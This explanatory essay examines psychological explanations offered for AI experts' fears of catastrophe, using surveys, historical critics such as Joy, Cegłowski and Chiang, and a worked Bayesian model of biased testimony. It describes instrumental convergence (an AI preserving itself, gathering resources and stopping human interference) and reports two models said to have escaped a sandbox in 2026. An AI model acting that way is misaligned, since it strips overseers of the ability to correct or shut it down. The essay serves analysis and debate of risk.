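# Psychological explanations of AI experts' fears of catastrophe

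## The claim and how it could be tested

Catastrophic pessimism is the belief that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Some AI experts (people who do research or engineering on AI systems, or who study their risks professionally) hold this belief, while others with the same training think it is baseless. Since training doesn't explain the disagreement, critics, journalists and some of the experts themselves have looked for psychological explanations of the pessimism. They suggest that the pessimists may be frightened, feel obsolete, want their work to matter, or spend too much time with people who agree with them. Each of these is a proposed psychological driver, meaning a cause of a belief other than the evidence and arguments for it. People also offer psychological explanations for why other experts aren't worried, usually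 involving their careers and self-image.

AI experts differ widely in their P(doom), the field's term for a person's stated probability of disaster. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers it effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates in between, including Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% and Yoshua Bengio's 20%. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, so a lack of qualifications can't explain the gap between them.

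Some of the spread comes from definitions. "Doom" can mean extinction, humanity's permanent loss of power, or something looser. Speakers also often leave out the date and their assumptions, which matter a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates that a standing panel of AI experts gave in May and June 2026 of the chance that, by 2100, AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median was 2% assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, and 10% assuming rapid progress. That fivefold difference is large, but too small to explain the gap between LeCun's figure and Yampolskiy's.

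### The argument for catastrophe

The case for worry begins with companies' efforts to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, which may succeed. Pessimists hold that nobody knows how to solve alignment, the problem of making such systems reliably pursue human values and interests, for systems more capable than their makers. A system with some other goal would still have reason to keep itself running, acquire resources and stop people from interfering, because those steps help with almost any goal. This tendency is called instrumental convergence. If the system is capable enough, people can no longer correct it or switch it off, a situation called loss of control, and a disaster after that point might leave no survivors to learn from the mistake.

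Every step is open to dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including LeCun and Yampolskiy. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies is any guide to a failure that allows no second try. Someone who weighs these questions against what AI systems can do, what they tend to do and whether people can control them is making a technical assessment.

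The argument doesn't refer to the state of mind of the person making it, which limits what psychology could show. A debunking argument holds that a belief deserves less trust because of what caused it. This can have some force when a listener hears only "99%", because the listener is then relying on the speaker's judgement, and a bias is a reason to trust that judgement less. It has no force against the claim that most goals give a system reason to avoid shutdown, because Yampolskiy's emotions don't affect whether that claim is true.

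The same goes for explanations of why some people are unworried. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) separate denial, which dismisses the danger outright, from scepticism, which grants some danger but doubts its extent. They sort both by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". They say early on that their analysis will implicitly reveal the critics' motivations, but later take the better position that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive.

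### Probability, worry and fear

Anyone who wants to explain experts' fears has to settle what needs explaining, because surveys have measured quite different things under that name.

One way to measure experts' fears is to ask them for a probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and asked 1,321 of them for the chance that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

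Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, about 3% named existential risk, well behind malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Karanam presents this as a corrective to media hype about extinction, but it's a weaker corrective than it looks, because a person's top worry doesn't show how likely they think anything else is. Grace and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. A scenario may deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and they concede that their data can't separate the two. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*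 (2024) avoids this problem by using separate sliders for the likelihood of AI-caused extinction and its impact.

Felt fear is an emotion, not an estimate. In the questionnaire in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), respondents separately rate their agreement with "I fear artificial intelligence" and "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind" on a scale from 1 to 10.

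Suppose an engineer named Marta works on speech recognition. In one survey, she puts the probability of extinction or something like it at 10%. In another, she lists "faked audio in elections" as her biggest worry, because she expects it next year and has heard the demos. She rates the statement "I fear artificial intelligence" a 2. She thinks about extinction perhaps twice a year and sleeps fine. Grace and colleagues would find her estimate to be twice their median, Karanam would count her among the 97% who named something other than existential risk, and a researcher studying fear would record her as calm. All three would be right. Now suppose her company replaces half her team with a model. Her fear rises to 7, but her probability stays at 10%. A researcher who measured only fear would wrongly conclude that seeing a model replace her colleagues had made Marta pessimistic about human survival.

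### What each driver predicts

Identity threat is the discomfort people feel when something contradicts how they see themselves, in this case as capable or beneficial researchers. One way to relieve it is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants for other reasons. An engineer who thinks her work is good for the world has a motive to find the case for catastrophe weak.

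Perceived loss of relevance is the sense that one's skills, speciality or species no longer matters because machines or better-funded rivals do the work. Someone who feels this might find it easier to believe that everything is ending than that only their own subfield is. The wish to matter gives people who work on preventing extinction a reason to believe the danger is real, because few jobs look more important. Fear is a driver when it makes a person judge bad outcomes to be more likely. The company people keep is also a driver, because they tend to absorb what those around them keep repeating.

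Claims about these drivers are much easier to find than measurements of them. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, DeepLearning.AI founder Andrew Ng explains well-informed people's warnings of extinction by pointing to incentives for doomsaying. *Between Fear and Desire, the Monster Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an essay that applies cultural theories of the monster to AI, traces fear of a rogue system to insecurity about human identity, agency and destructiveness. Both ideas might be right, but neither piece measures the driver in the experts concerned. Ng infers a motive from an incentive, and the essay interprets what fear signifies.

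Loose versions of these explanations also fit any result. If a researcher feels threatened by a language model, a proponent can say she is defending her identity when she calls the danger overblown, or that the threat has made her more fearful when she calls it extreme. To make an explanation testable, its proponents have to specify in advance a group of people and the direction in which that group's estimates should differ or move.

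| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting an identity as a beneficial builder | Builders give lower estimates than equally informed people who don't build, and raise them after they stop building | Builders who leave keep their old estimates |
| Perceived loss of relevance | Researchers whose speciality has lost its importance raise their estimates more than colleagues whose speciality still thrives | Both groups move by the same amount |
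| Wish to matter | People who earn their living by studying the risk give higher estimates, and the rise comes after they take the job | Their estimates were just as high beforehand |
| Fear | Estimates move with mood, even when the mood has nothing to do with AI | Fear rises and falls while estimates stay put |
| Company | Estimates drift towards those of new colleagues | People change circles and keep their estimates |
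| Technical assessment (the rival) | Estimates follow evidence about AI systems, whatever the person's position | Estimates change with position while the evidence stands still |

Drivers can also cancel out. Suppose a language researcher builds models for a living, and a bigger lab's system has just made her speciality pointless. She has one motive to play the danger down and another to play it up. An average change of zero in a group of such people could mean that both motives had strong but opposite effects, or that neither had any effect.

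The rival explanation doesn't predict that experts will agree, since people who start from different forecasts can read the same evidence and still disagree. Koçak and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the root disagreements in the podcast's whole debate on existential risk concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. We would expect this pattern whether experts argue from evidence or engage in motivated reasoning, which also requires forecasts and causal claims. Koçak and colleagues analysed stated reasoning and make no claim about why speakers argue as they do.

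### Why correlations leave the question open

Suppose a survey finds that people who work in AI safety give higher estimates of the risk of catastrophe than other AI researchers do. We would expect this result if the wish to matter explains their fears, but they may have sought the work because they already expected catastrophe. Reverse causation could also account for evidence that seems to support the other explanations. A researcher who concludes that AI will soon surpass everyone has good reason to feel that her speciality no longer matters. Field's modest correlation (−0.23) between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that catastrophic risks are overstated is ambiguous in the same way, since reading about the subject may cause worry or result from it.

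A selection effect is a pattern that comes from who enters a field or answers a survey, not from anything that changed their minds. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey by Grace and colleagues, Katja Grace looks separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They had no special reason to complete the survey, and their median for extinction or similar was also 5%, so concerned people being more likely to respond doesn't explain that median. No similar check covers people who never became AI researchers or who quit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) mentions that career selection could lower researchers' estimates, which is plausible if those most alarmed by the technology choose not to build it.

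Common causes are harder to deal with. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The letter came after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. Such an escape is evidence about whether people can control AI systems, but it is also frightening, and colleagues talk about it. Fear and estimates of risk could therefore rise together without either causing the other.

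Repetition can have the same result. In what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, regardless of the evidence. Lichtenberg applies the idea to Jacob Coxon, whose post on resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI in 2024. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so neither the size of Coxon's audience nor a cascade, if there was one, is evidence of whether his claim is true.

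### A design that could separate the explanations

A better test would put the same questions to people before and after they change positions, and to similar people who stay in theirs over the same period. Both groups read the same news, so comparing them would help separate its effect from that of the change in position. If new safety researchers gave equally high estimates a year before they took the job, the wish to matter would lose its best evidence as an explanation. If people who build AI raise their estimates only after leaving their company, and colleagues who stay don't, that would be some evidence for identity protection. It wouldn't be conclusive, because people who leave may just feel free to say what they thought all along. Anonymous answers would help with that problem.

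The reason for the change also matters. People who resign have often changed their minds first, so resignations reintroduce the problem of reverse causation. Changes that people don't choose, such as a lab closing or a research area suddenly becoming obsolete, are better tests. The questionnaire would have to cover felt fear and beliefs about AI capabilities, as well as the probability people assign to catastrophe, to show which changed first.

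Kestin and Soares carried out a small before-and-after study, though not of a change in position. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put objections to him. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and 29 of the 35 who changed their answer moved up. A single survey would have missed how these changes varied with experience. Newcomers and experienced attendees arrived with similar estimates but left with different ones. Among those with little prior exposure, 60% moved up, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two moved down.

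This is weak evidence about what drives experts' fears. Kestin and Soares had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and ten experts are too few to show much. People also filled in the second questionnaire straight after an hour with the speaker, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have raised the answers. The audience encountered arguments, company and possibly fright together, so any of these could have caused the rise.

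The Forecasting Research Institute already has the most expensive part of the design, a panel of experts who answer questions in waves. To test the drivers, it would need to ask about catastrophe in the same words each time, record the experts' fear and job changes, and wait until enough of them had changed jobs.

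## Early explanations of why experts predict catastrophe

For most of AI's history, nobody had a panel of experts to question, so anyone who wondered why a computer scientist feared computers had to rely on what that person had written. The critics who offered psychological explanations mostly did so without empirical research.

### Insiders who turned critic

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to criticize AI through his own work. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he described his alarm at how people responded to it. Some psychiatrists thought it could grow into automated therapy, and his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

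Weizenbaum argued that people shouldn't let computers, however capable, make decisions that call for human judgement, but he didn't predict extinction. He also worried about surveillance. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker recalls that in 1976 Weizenbaum warned his class of graduate students against working on automatic speech recognition because he could conceive of no use for it except government spying. This was a fear of how people would use the technology, not of a machine escaping human control.

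Bill Joy, the cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came much closer to catastrophic pessimism in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Karin (2000), a supercomputing director who replied to him, noted that Joy had also co-chaired the US president's advisory committee on information technology. Joy thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might end the human species, largely because their products could copy themselves and get out of control.

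Joy dated his unease to an evening in autumn 1998. In a hotel bar, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was arguing that humans would become robots or fuse with them, while the philosopher John Searle objected that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record. The following summer a physicist friend, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy, who had expected progress in computer chips to reach physical limits around 2010, now expected it to continue for another thirty years and to produce, by 2030, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day.

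This changed how he saw his job. He wrote that he might be making tools that others would use to build humanity's replacement, which made him "very uncomfortable". He had always believed that more reliable software made the world better. If he came to believe the opposite, he thought he would be morally obliged to stop, and he could imagine that day coming. He felt this responsibility only for work he might still do.

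Joy's discomfort is a fairly clear case of identity threat. The identity explanation predicts that he would play the danger down, but he published about 20 pages emphasizing it. Perceived loss of relevance doesn't fit him any better, since he was at the height of his career. He says his fears grew when he heard new technical forecasts, which suggests technical assessment, but he heard them from people he admired, which suggests the influence of company. His account may also be unreliable, because he wrote it more than a year after the story began and people often misjudge the causes of their own beliefs.

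Joy also explained why he hadn't worried sooner. In the 1980s he read *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's book about building things molecule by molecule, and it gave him "a sense of calm". He felt that a future of abundance was coming anyway, so he needn't stay up all night working. When he reread the book more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its long section on dangers. This is one man's recollection, but it's a rare first-hand report of wishful reading by an expert who wasn't worried at the time. Joy was less careful about other people. He wrote that he didn't know "where these people hide their fear", referring to colleagues who knew the dangers and kept quiet, and he took it for granted that they were afraid.

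Later explanations are about AI experts who fear catastrophe, a description that Weizenbaum and Joy each fit only partly. Weizenbaum worked on AI but didn't expect it to kill everyone. Joy thought extinction was possible, but said he had never felt he was building an intelligent machine when he designed software and chips.

### Prestige and anxiety

Kurzweil's book frightened Joy, but Kurzweil had meant it as a forecast of near-immortality. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University whom Joy also read with alarm, expected robots to succeed the human species. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in 2010 that books like these follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt present gives way to a perfect world whose inhabitants have new and glorious bodies. In the newer versions, evolution or technological progress brings about the change instead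 of God. Geraci added that these visions brought prestige to AI and robotics and made the research easier to fund.

Geraci's evidence did concern experts. He read what prominent roboticists wrote for the public and spent time among researchers at Carnegie Mellon. But this evidence can't establish that prestige caused their predictions, because an idea may benefit a field without anybody believing it for that reason, and may still be true. Stronger evidence would be, for example, that researchers' predictions grew bolder when money was short, or that those with secure funding made fewer of them. The writers he studied were also mostly promising salvation. It isn't obvious that a researcher gains the same prestige by announcing that his field may kill everyone, although later critics have said that AI company staff do.

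The anthropologist Beth Singler looked at fear more directly. In work presented in 2018, she proposed an "anthropology of anxiety", meaning close attention to when people express fear, what form it takes and which cultural stories it draws on. One of the two groups she observed was at a two-day conference in Britain, held by a philosophical society whose members hoped technology would abolish suffering and death. Between 50 and 60 people attended on the busier day, most of them young male undergraduates. When she suggested to some attendees that their search for an ultimate ethical truth sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

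The other was LessWrong, an online forum about rationality founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to create it. If so, understanding the argument would put readers in danger. Yudkowsky banned the subject and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Others on the forum compared the argument to what they had heard in Sunday school.

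Singler explained the anxiety with an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as "matter out of place". Singler saw AI as mind out of place, which makes people uneasy because they perceive a mind where they don't expect one. *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, a 2020 op-ed in the Los Angeles Times, similarly argued that a thinking machine contradicts people's deep belief that mind and matter are separate. It claimed that people resolve the conflict by imagining an immaterial mind inside the machine, find the mixture frightening, and then mistake their fear for a sign of danger. The op-ed is about people in general, and AI researchers seem unlikely to react this way because most of them take it for granted that thinking can be mechanical.

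Nearly all of Singler's subjects were enthusiasts too. Yudkowsky studied the risk professionally, but in the episode she describes, he was reporting other people's distress. The episode also counts against the idea that fear explains belief. Roko's readers became frightened after meeting an argument they found hard to dismiss, and Joy describes the same order of events.

### Grandiosity and the outside view

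Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, combined several of these explanations in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words. The talk criticized a book of the same name by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a machine as intelligent as a person might quickly redesign itself into something far more intelligent, with goals that left no room for people. Cegłowski attacked the idea in two ways. The first, which he called the inside view, was to judge the arguments on their merits, and he thought they were poor. He argued that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee control, since Stephen Hawking, for example, was much more intelligent than a cat but couldn't have talked one into a carrier.

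Taking the outside view means ignoring the arguments and looking at the people who make them. Cegłowski gives the example of visitors in robes who come to the door with an apparently watertight case that a UFO will arrive in two years. They live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He advises judging their claim by how they dress and behave.

Cegłowski looked at the fear of AI from the outside and saw mainly grandiosity. Bostrom counts so many possible future lives that no other problem can compete with AI, and Cegłowski thought this was a heavy burden to put on a 20-year-old developer. He also saw the belief as a religion for people who would be embarrassed to have one, with an all-powerful being, an urgent need to act, appeals for money and, by his count, four routes to immortality. In his view, enthusiasts earned credibility with each other by following a chain of reasoning to the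 most outlandish conclusion. He compared them to nine-year-olds in a tent, scared by the shadows they cast with their own flashlights.

Cegłowski's evidence was anecdotal, and much of it was about himself. He described driving home through Vermont in his twenties, listening to a late-night programme about conspiracies, and pulling over under a streetlight because he was sure a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was very easy to persuade, and he recognised the feeling when he read about superintelligence. He named Bostrom, Hawking, Kurzweil, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, along with "a whole raft" of investors. Hardly any of them were doing AI research. He may have described a Silicon Valley subculture accurately, but he gave no reason to think that frightened AI researchers had got their fears from it.

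Grandiosity is also a poor explanation of fear, because a person who longs to live at the most important moment in history can satisfy that wish by expecting AI to bring paradise. At most, the wish explains why people believe in superintelligence at all, but not why the idea thrilled Kurzweil and appalled Joy.

Gray's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addressed Cegłowski's two views separately. It went through the arguments about AI in detail before turning to how people discuss them. In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended Cegłowski's talk, quoting his line that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers" and "completely inaccessible to experiment". The quotation omitted the words that followed in 2016, "given our current technology", which matter because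 by 2026 people could test AI systems for worrying behaviour. The sandbox escape that alarmed AI company staff happened a month after the Boing Boing article.

### Projection

Cegłowski's tent is an image of projection, in which people unconsciously attribute their own traits to somebody else. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang devoted an essay to this charge, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He started from Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that this AI does what every technology startup dreams of doing, because it grows exponentially and crushes its competitors with no regard for whether it should stop. He concluded that technology billionaires had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

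He supported this by pointing to resemblances, such as Facebook's former motto, "Move fast and break things", and the way Uber found drivers by steering people with bad credit into car loans. His subjects were Musk, Bill Gates and unnamed "technologists", and he didn't report on anybody's thoughts.

Chiang did properly test one explanation, the cynical view that big technology companies talk up superintelligence to distract the public from their trade in personal data. He reasoned that if this were true, Mark Zuckerberg should be giving the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was "pretty complacent" about AI. So Chiang dropped the idea and granted that the fears were probably genuine. He didn't notice that the same fact counts against projection, the idea that ruthless founders see their own ruthlessness in AI. If that were right, Zuckerberg ought to have been terrified, since he ran the company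 whose motto Chiang offers as a blueprint for a civilisation-destroying machine.

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, had already argued more generally that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He reasons that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that the ends come from somewhere else. Humans want to dominate because natural selection made them competitive, but an engineered system needn't share that desire. His only evidence about the psychology of people who predict disaster is that many of them never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems and uninterested in conquest.

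Pessimists accept Pinker's premise that an intelligent system can have almost any goal, which is a standard part of their own argument. They argue that the danger comes from instrumental convergence, which requires no lust for power. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about the subject for years without showing any familiarity with this idea.

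That isn't entirely fair, because Pinker's later essay does discuss machines that do harm while pursuing a harmless goal, such as an AI that floods a town to maintain a dam's water level. He calls these scenarios self-refuting because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful system but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a system that is brilliant but misunderstands what its makers meant. Pessimists reply that a system could understand what its makers meant and have no motive to do it. This dispute is about engineering, and Pinker's explanation about alpha males does nothing to resolve it.

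There is some evidence that writers on AI risk do picture AI as a kind of person. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that human-like conceptions of AI prevailed. In one paper, AI systems acquire motives by becoming aware of their own mortality. Bareis and colleagues also raise the possibility that such risks are "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have compared with the ones people actually face. Chiang had a similar suspicion, remarking that it's more fun to think about making AI friendly than about regulating an industry. But because the review covers only texts, it can't easily distinguish an author who is projecting from one who writes carelessly. Many of the papers also come from outside AI research.

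The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He objected that one can find resemblances between any idea and the circumstances of the people who believe it. For example, one could say that physicists came to believe in collapsed stars that suck up everything around them because Einstein was a superstar whose fame helped science departments suck up money from the humanities. Similarly, Watson and Crick worked closely together and discovered a molecule made of two intertwined strands. Since the method "debunks" black holes and DNA as easily as AI risk, finding such a resemblance is not evidence against AI risk.

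Alexander also objected on clinical grounds. He is reluctant to diagnose projection in a patient he doesn't know very well, because it gives the listener an excuse to ignore what the patient is saying. He describes people who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, suggest that she unconsciously hates them herself, and are astonished when the husband turns out to be abusing them. He also thought Chiang had the history wrong. The theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who Alexander thought was then living in Chicago, and philosophers and scientists endorsed it before technology billionaires did. In Alexander's view, it therefore couldn't have started with people in Silicon Valley projecting their own traits onto AI.

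### The record of failed apocalypses

A recent version of the outside view appeals to history instead of diagnosing individual experts. Palladium's April 2026 essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* begins by listing things predicted to destroy civilisation: nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. None has done so yet, and the essayist concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". On this view, something other than the evidence must be keeping demand up. The essayist concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and that readers should judge each separately.

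The history in the essay is more convincing than the slogan. The essayist finds no predictions of technological catastrophe at the start of the Industrial Revolution, yet if a taste for doom were simply part of human nature, they should have appeared as soon as technology began to change quickly. Late in the 19th century some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took almost no notice. The first prediction of technological apocalypse to gain a mass following appeared just after the First World War, when writers on every subject began to warn that the next war would destroy civilisation. The essayist quotes a 1932 history of mining that digresses to compare modern nations with Nineveh.

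This sequence makes a psychological explanation less necessary. People became afraid of industrial weapons after those weapons had killed on a scale that no one alive had seen. They reasoned, correctly as the essayist says, that the weapons would get worse, and some foresaw the bombing of cities. But they underestimated how much a civilisation can survive. Their fear also led governments to act, for instance by limiting warships in the Washington Naval Treaty. When people act on a warning, it becomes hard to tell whether it was useful or a false alarm.

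A run of failed predictions is some reason to start with a low estimate for the next one. That reason is weaker than it looks for extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. The essay also concerns what the public and its commentators believed, and it offers no evidence that an AI researcher in 2026 is worried for the same reasons as a mining historian in 1932.

### When the source of a belief matters

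Joy had faced the question of whether a belief's origins bear on its truth when he read Kurzweil's book. The passage that disturbed him most described people becoming so dependent on machines that turning them off would be suicide. On the next page he found that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy began handing the book to other friends and watching them discover who had written the words. He thought Kaczynski was criminally insane, but wrote that calling him a Luddite "does not dismiss his argument".

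Dismissing the argument for that reason would be an example of the genetic fallacy, concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. Kaczynski's hatred of technology may explain why he went looking for such an argument, but whether people can become too dependent on a system to switch it off depends on the people and the system. This reply has limits, though. One of Alexander's readers pointed out under his post that if Chiang's reasoning is bad, he could still be right for some other reason.

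The narrower claim that bias makes an expert's warning weaker testimony still holds. Testimony is good evidence when the speaker would have said something different if the facts had been different. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much bias can weaken that connection between the facts and what the speaker says.

Suppose a listener starts with a 5% probability that the risk is high, which is odds of 1 to 19. Experts issue a warning with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it's low. A warning is therefore four times as likely if the risk is high as if it's low, and this ratio is called the likelihood ratio. After a warning, the listener multiplies the odds by 4 to get 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%.

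Now suppose that half of the experts would warn regardless, because they are anxious or enjoy the attention, and the rest respond to the evidence as before. If the risk is high, the probability of a warning is 0.5 plus half of 0.8, or 0.9. If the risk is low, it is 0.5 plus half of 0.2, or 0.6. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and a warning raises the listener's probability that the risk is high from 5% to only about 7%.

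The opposite bias, toward silence, makes silence less informative but doesn't weaken the evidence from a warning. Suppose half of the experts would stay silent regardless of the evidence, to protect their careers or their opinion of themselves. The probability of a warning drops to 0.4 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it's low, so the ratio is still 4. The ratio for silence rises from 0.25 (0.2 divided by 0.8) when every expert responds to the evidence to about 0.67 (0.6 divided by 0.9).

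| Invented group of experts | Ratio for a warning | 5% becomes, after a warning | Ratio for silence | 5% becomes, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respond to the evidence | 4 | 17% | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| Half would warn regardless | 1.5 | 7% | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| Half would stay silent regardless | 4 | 17% | 0.67 | 3.4% |

If every expert would warn whether or not the danger were real, the ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 5%. In this model, a speaker's bias can make a warning uninformative but can't make it evidence of safety, so nobody should end up less worried than before they heard it. Debunkers sometimes claim more than this allows, by treating the bias as a reason to worry less.

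The people experts associate with also matter, because they can affect whether experts form their views independently. Two experts who reach their views independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, together multiply the odds by 16 and raise the listener's estimate from 5% to about 46%. If the second expert is only repeating the first, the estimate should rise only to 17%. A letter with a hundred signatures could therefore provide as much evidence as a hundred independent opinions, as little as one, or anything in between.

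Applying these explanations to real experts requires knowing how many of them would warn, or keep quiet, whatever the evidence. None of the early critics tried to find out. Cegłowski and Chiang wrote mostly about investors and founders. Even if half of those people would sound the alarm regardless, a listener still wouldn't know how far to discount a machine-learning researcher's warning. The critics could also have considered people like the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who already feared that machines would diminish the human mind. They rarely discussed experts who would keep quiet whatever the evidence, though Joy touched on the possibility in his remark about hidden fear.

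An expert's psychology is a reason to discount only the claims that listeners must take on trust. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Joy, the worry came from a calculation by the physicist Edward Teller. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and Teller said he later ruled it out entirely. Other physicists could redo the calculations, so nobody had to decide whether Teller was an anxious man.

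Cegłowski opened his talk with the same episode and said it had ended well because the laws that govern nuclear reactions were simple and people understood them. No one could do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence in 2016, so audiences were left to judge the speakers. When others can repeat a test, such as one of whether an AI system will break out of a sandbox, the result doesn't depend on the researcher's temperament. A frightened researcher and a complacent one may still choose different tests to run and different results to publish, so outsiders also need to see the tests that found nothing.

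## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers since 2012

The early critics explained the fears of a few prominent people without knowing how common those fears were among researchers. Almost the only data came from 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. He asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Nobody made a living from studying this risk in 1972, and the machines could do very little, so a good number of researchers can worry without a safety profession or an impressive product to prompt them.

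The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recalled Michie's poll when they reported a survey of their own.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. The researchers asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They also estimated the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level.

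| Group | Replies | Mean probability of existential catastrophe | Median chance of far surpassing humans within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% | 60% |
| Participants in two 2012 Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 24% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 6% | 55% |
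| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% | 50% |

Müller and Bostrom call the first two groups "theoretical" and the other two "technical", but they also say that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. The highest estimate therefore came from a group made up mostly of technical people who wanted the field to pursue general AI, so the results don't divide neatly into worried philosophers and unworried engineers. If researchers protect their self-image by playing the danger down, this group had as much reason to do so as any. Its members also expected AI to have an enormous effect, good or bad, and gave only 12% to a more or less neutral outcome, compared with about 20% in each of the other groups.

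That expectation may explain some of the AGI group's pessimism, but not the philosophers'. The philosophy conference and the Greek association had similar expectations about machines surpassing people, yet the conference group's estimate of catastrophe was three times as high. Chance could account for part of the difference, since the groups gave 43 and 26 replies respectively.

The two more pessimistic groups had also both attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom, or Müller alone, had organised or hosted. The AGI group received the questionnaire about ten days after the Oxford meetings, one of which was about the risks of AGI. Its members could have become more pessimistic there, or they could have gone because they already took the risks seriously.

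The survey's best-known result is a chance of about one in three that the outcome would be "bad" or "extremely bad". Two-thirds of the replies came from the conference groups, so this figure mostly reflects their views. The most-cited authors put the chance at 21%.

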